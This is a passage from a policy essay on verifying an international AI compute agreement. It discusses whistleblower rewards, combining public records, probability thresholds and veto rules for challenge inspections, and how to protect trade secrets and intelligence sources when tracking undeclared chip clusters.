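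The draft AI agreement could have a similar problem. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would adopt the budget by consensus. Either country could therefore block funding for the investigators, even while it was under investigation.

### Paying for tips

An insider's tip can add more evidence than another invoice because it usually comes from a different source. If a shipping clerk reports an odd delivery address and a technician separately describes the site, their accounts are more independent than two records of the same order.

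Wasil and colleagues propose financial rewards for verified information and cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. In one case, three people exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. The company paid $415 million to settle, and the three received $83 million.

That model needs changing for a state program because there is no company fine to fund the reward, so governments would have to set the money aside beforehand. Even $83 million would be only about 1% of what the larger covert program costs over three years. The other parties could easily afford a reward that size, which would be enormous for an engineer.

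Scher and colleagues are more cautious about payments, which they write might look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". Their draft relies on protection instead. It would void confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting breaches and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These protections would cover suppliers and contractors as well as employees, which matters for purchases because a foreign supplier can talk without first having to escape.

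Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but uncertain to work, since that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. A state could cut its staff off from outsiders, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews. Scher also proposes sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters or look for chip owners willing to sell to a secret project. A covert buyer would then have to worry that any new supplier worked for an investigator.

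Rewards would also attract false tips. Almost all the American intelligence about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Purchase records can help expose such stories. If an informant describes a site with 10,000 chips, investigators can check whether anyone bought the cooling equipment and transformers it would need.

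### Combining open records

Members of the public could do some of the searching. An informal proposal called "AML for AI" (AML stands for anti-money laundering) would combine public records of companies, tenders, trade, building permits, electricity use and job advertisements. Software would link records that share an owner or an address, so a trading company's imports would appear beside a building permit for the same street.

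This would cost little and could begin before any agreement existed. But it would work best in the countries that publish the most, which are already the easiest to investigate.

The main danger would be counting related records as separate clues. Suppose software finds five clues at one address, each with a ratio of 3: a permit, a transformer, power use, imports and job advertisements. If they are independent, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243, and a 1% chance becomes 71%. But a new car factory could explain all five. Together they might then be worth little more than one clue, and the chance would be about 3%. A public project that published the 71% figure could harm an innocent company.

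### When should inspectors go?

The probability needed to justify an inspection depends on how much worse it would be to miss a program than to search an innocent site. If a government thinks missing one would be 20 times worse, it should favor an inspection whenever the chance that a program exists is above about 5%. The first clue in the invented example is enough to meet that standard.

Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so checking 500 flagged firms there would take at least 25 years. If investigators first narrowed the list to 20 unrelated sites, each with an 11% chance of hiding a program, they would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one.

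They can do much of that narrowing without visiting anyone. A seller can confirm a delivery address, and a satellite image may show whether the building has enough cooling. The draft also lets a government raise its concern with the suspected state, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days. That could clear up an honest mistake, but it would also alert a state hiding a program that it was under suspicion.

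Under the draft, a government that is still suspicious can request a challenge inspection, but the Executive Council has to approve it by consensus. The United States or China could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look bad, but other governments would still not know what was in the building.

Scher and colleagues modeled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a stronger rule that an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council members vote to stop it. But no country had asked for such an inspection by 2025, so a right to inspect may not be much use if governments are reluctant to accuse each other.

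Once the council approves an inspection, the state has 24 hours to open the site, and officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving it. A program with 10,000 H100s in eight-chip servers would have 1,250 servers to move, along with cables and cooling equipment, and could hardly clear the building in a day. A cluster just over the 16-chip limit might have only three servers, which a van could take away during the five days allowed for an explanation.

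The register makes the inspectors' job simpler because, if the agreement bans undeclared clusters, they only have to find the chips. Without a register, they would have to work out what the chips had been used for.

### Trade secrets, intelligence sources and spying

Chip makers would dislike handing over their sales records, because these show which customers are expanding, how fast, and what they pay. Inspectors don't need most of this information. They could match serial numbers and delivery addresses without seeing prices, and checking only a sample of sales would limit how much they saw of any one seller's business.

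The size threshold also affects how many companies have to share such information. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could compromise sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power, and they would limit it to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Scher and colleagues' much lower threshold would cover many more ordinary businesses. It would catch smaller breaches, but the 95% compliance in the table would be harder to reach among thousands of small buyers than among a few dozen large ones.

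Governments may also refuse to share what they know. If a spy at a bank revealed the payment, sharing that evidence with an international body could expose the spy. In Iraq, the IAEA repeatedly asked governments for information it could act on. It received more toward the end, but still only a limited amount.

The draft could make this problem worse. It requires the agreement's technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Under a literal reading, another country's report about a suspected Chinese front company would go to Beijing. A separate clause protects whistleblowers' identities, but a detailed tip can reveal who wrote it even without a name. The negotiators would need to add an exception that withholds such reports from the suspected state, at least until inspectors had reached the site.

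Inspectors cannot take a government's word for secret evidence. The IAEA examined documents that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger and concluded that they were forgeries. Ordinary purchase records can help inspectors check a claim without exposing its source. A government that learns about an order from a spy can look for the same order in a supplier's files or customs data, then show inspectors that record instead. Inspectors can then check it with the seller.

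Fear of economic spying may be the hardest objection to overcome, because the inspectors would often come from a rival state and the sites would hold some of the most valuable software in the world. The draft lets the inspected state reject individual inspectors and restricts what the team may report. Limiting what inspectors can access would help more, since they can count chips and read serial numbers without opening any files, and that is enough to show whether a cluster is on the register.
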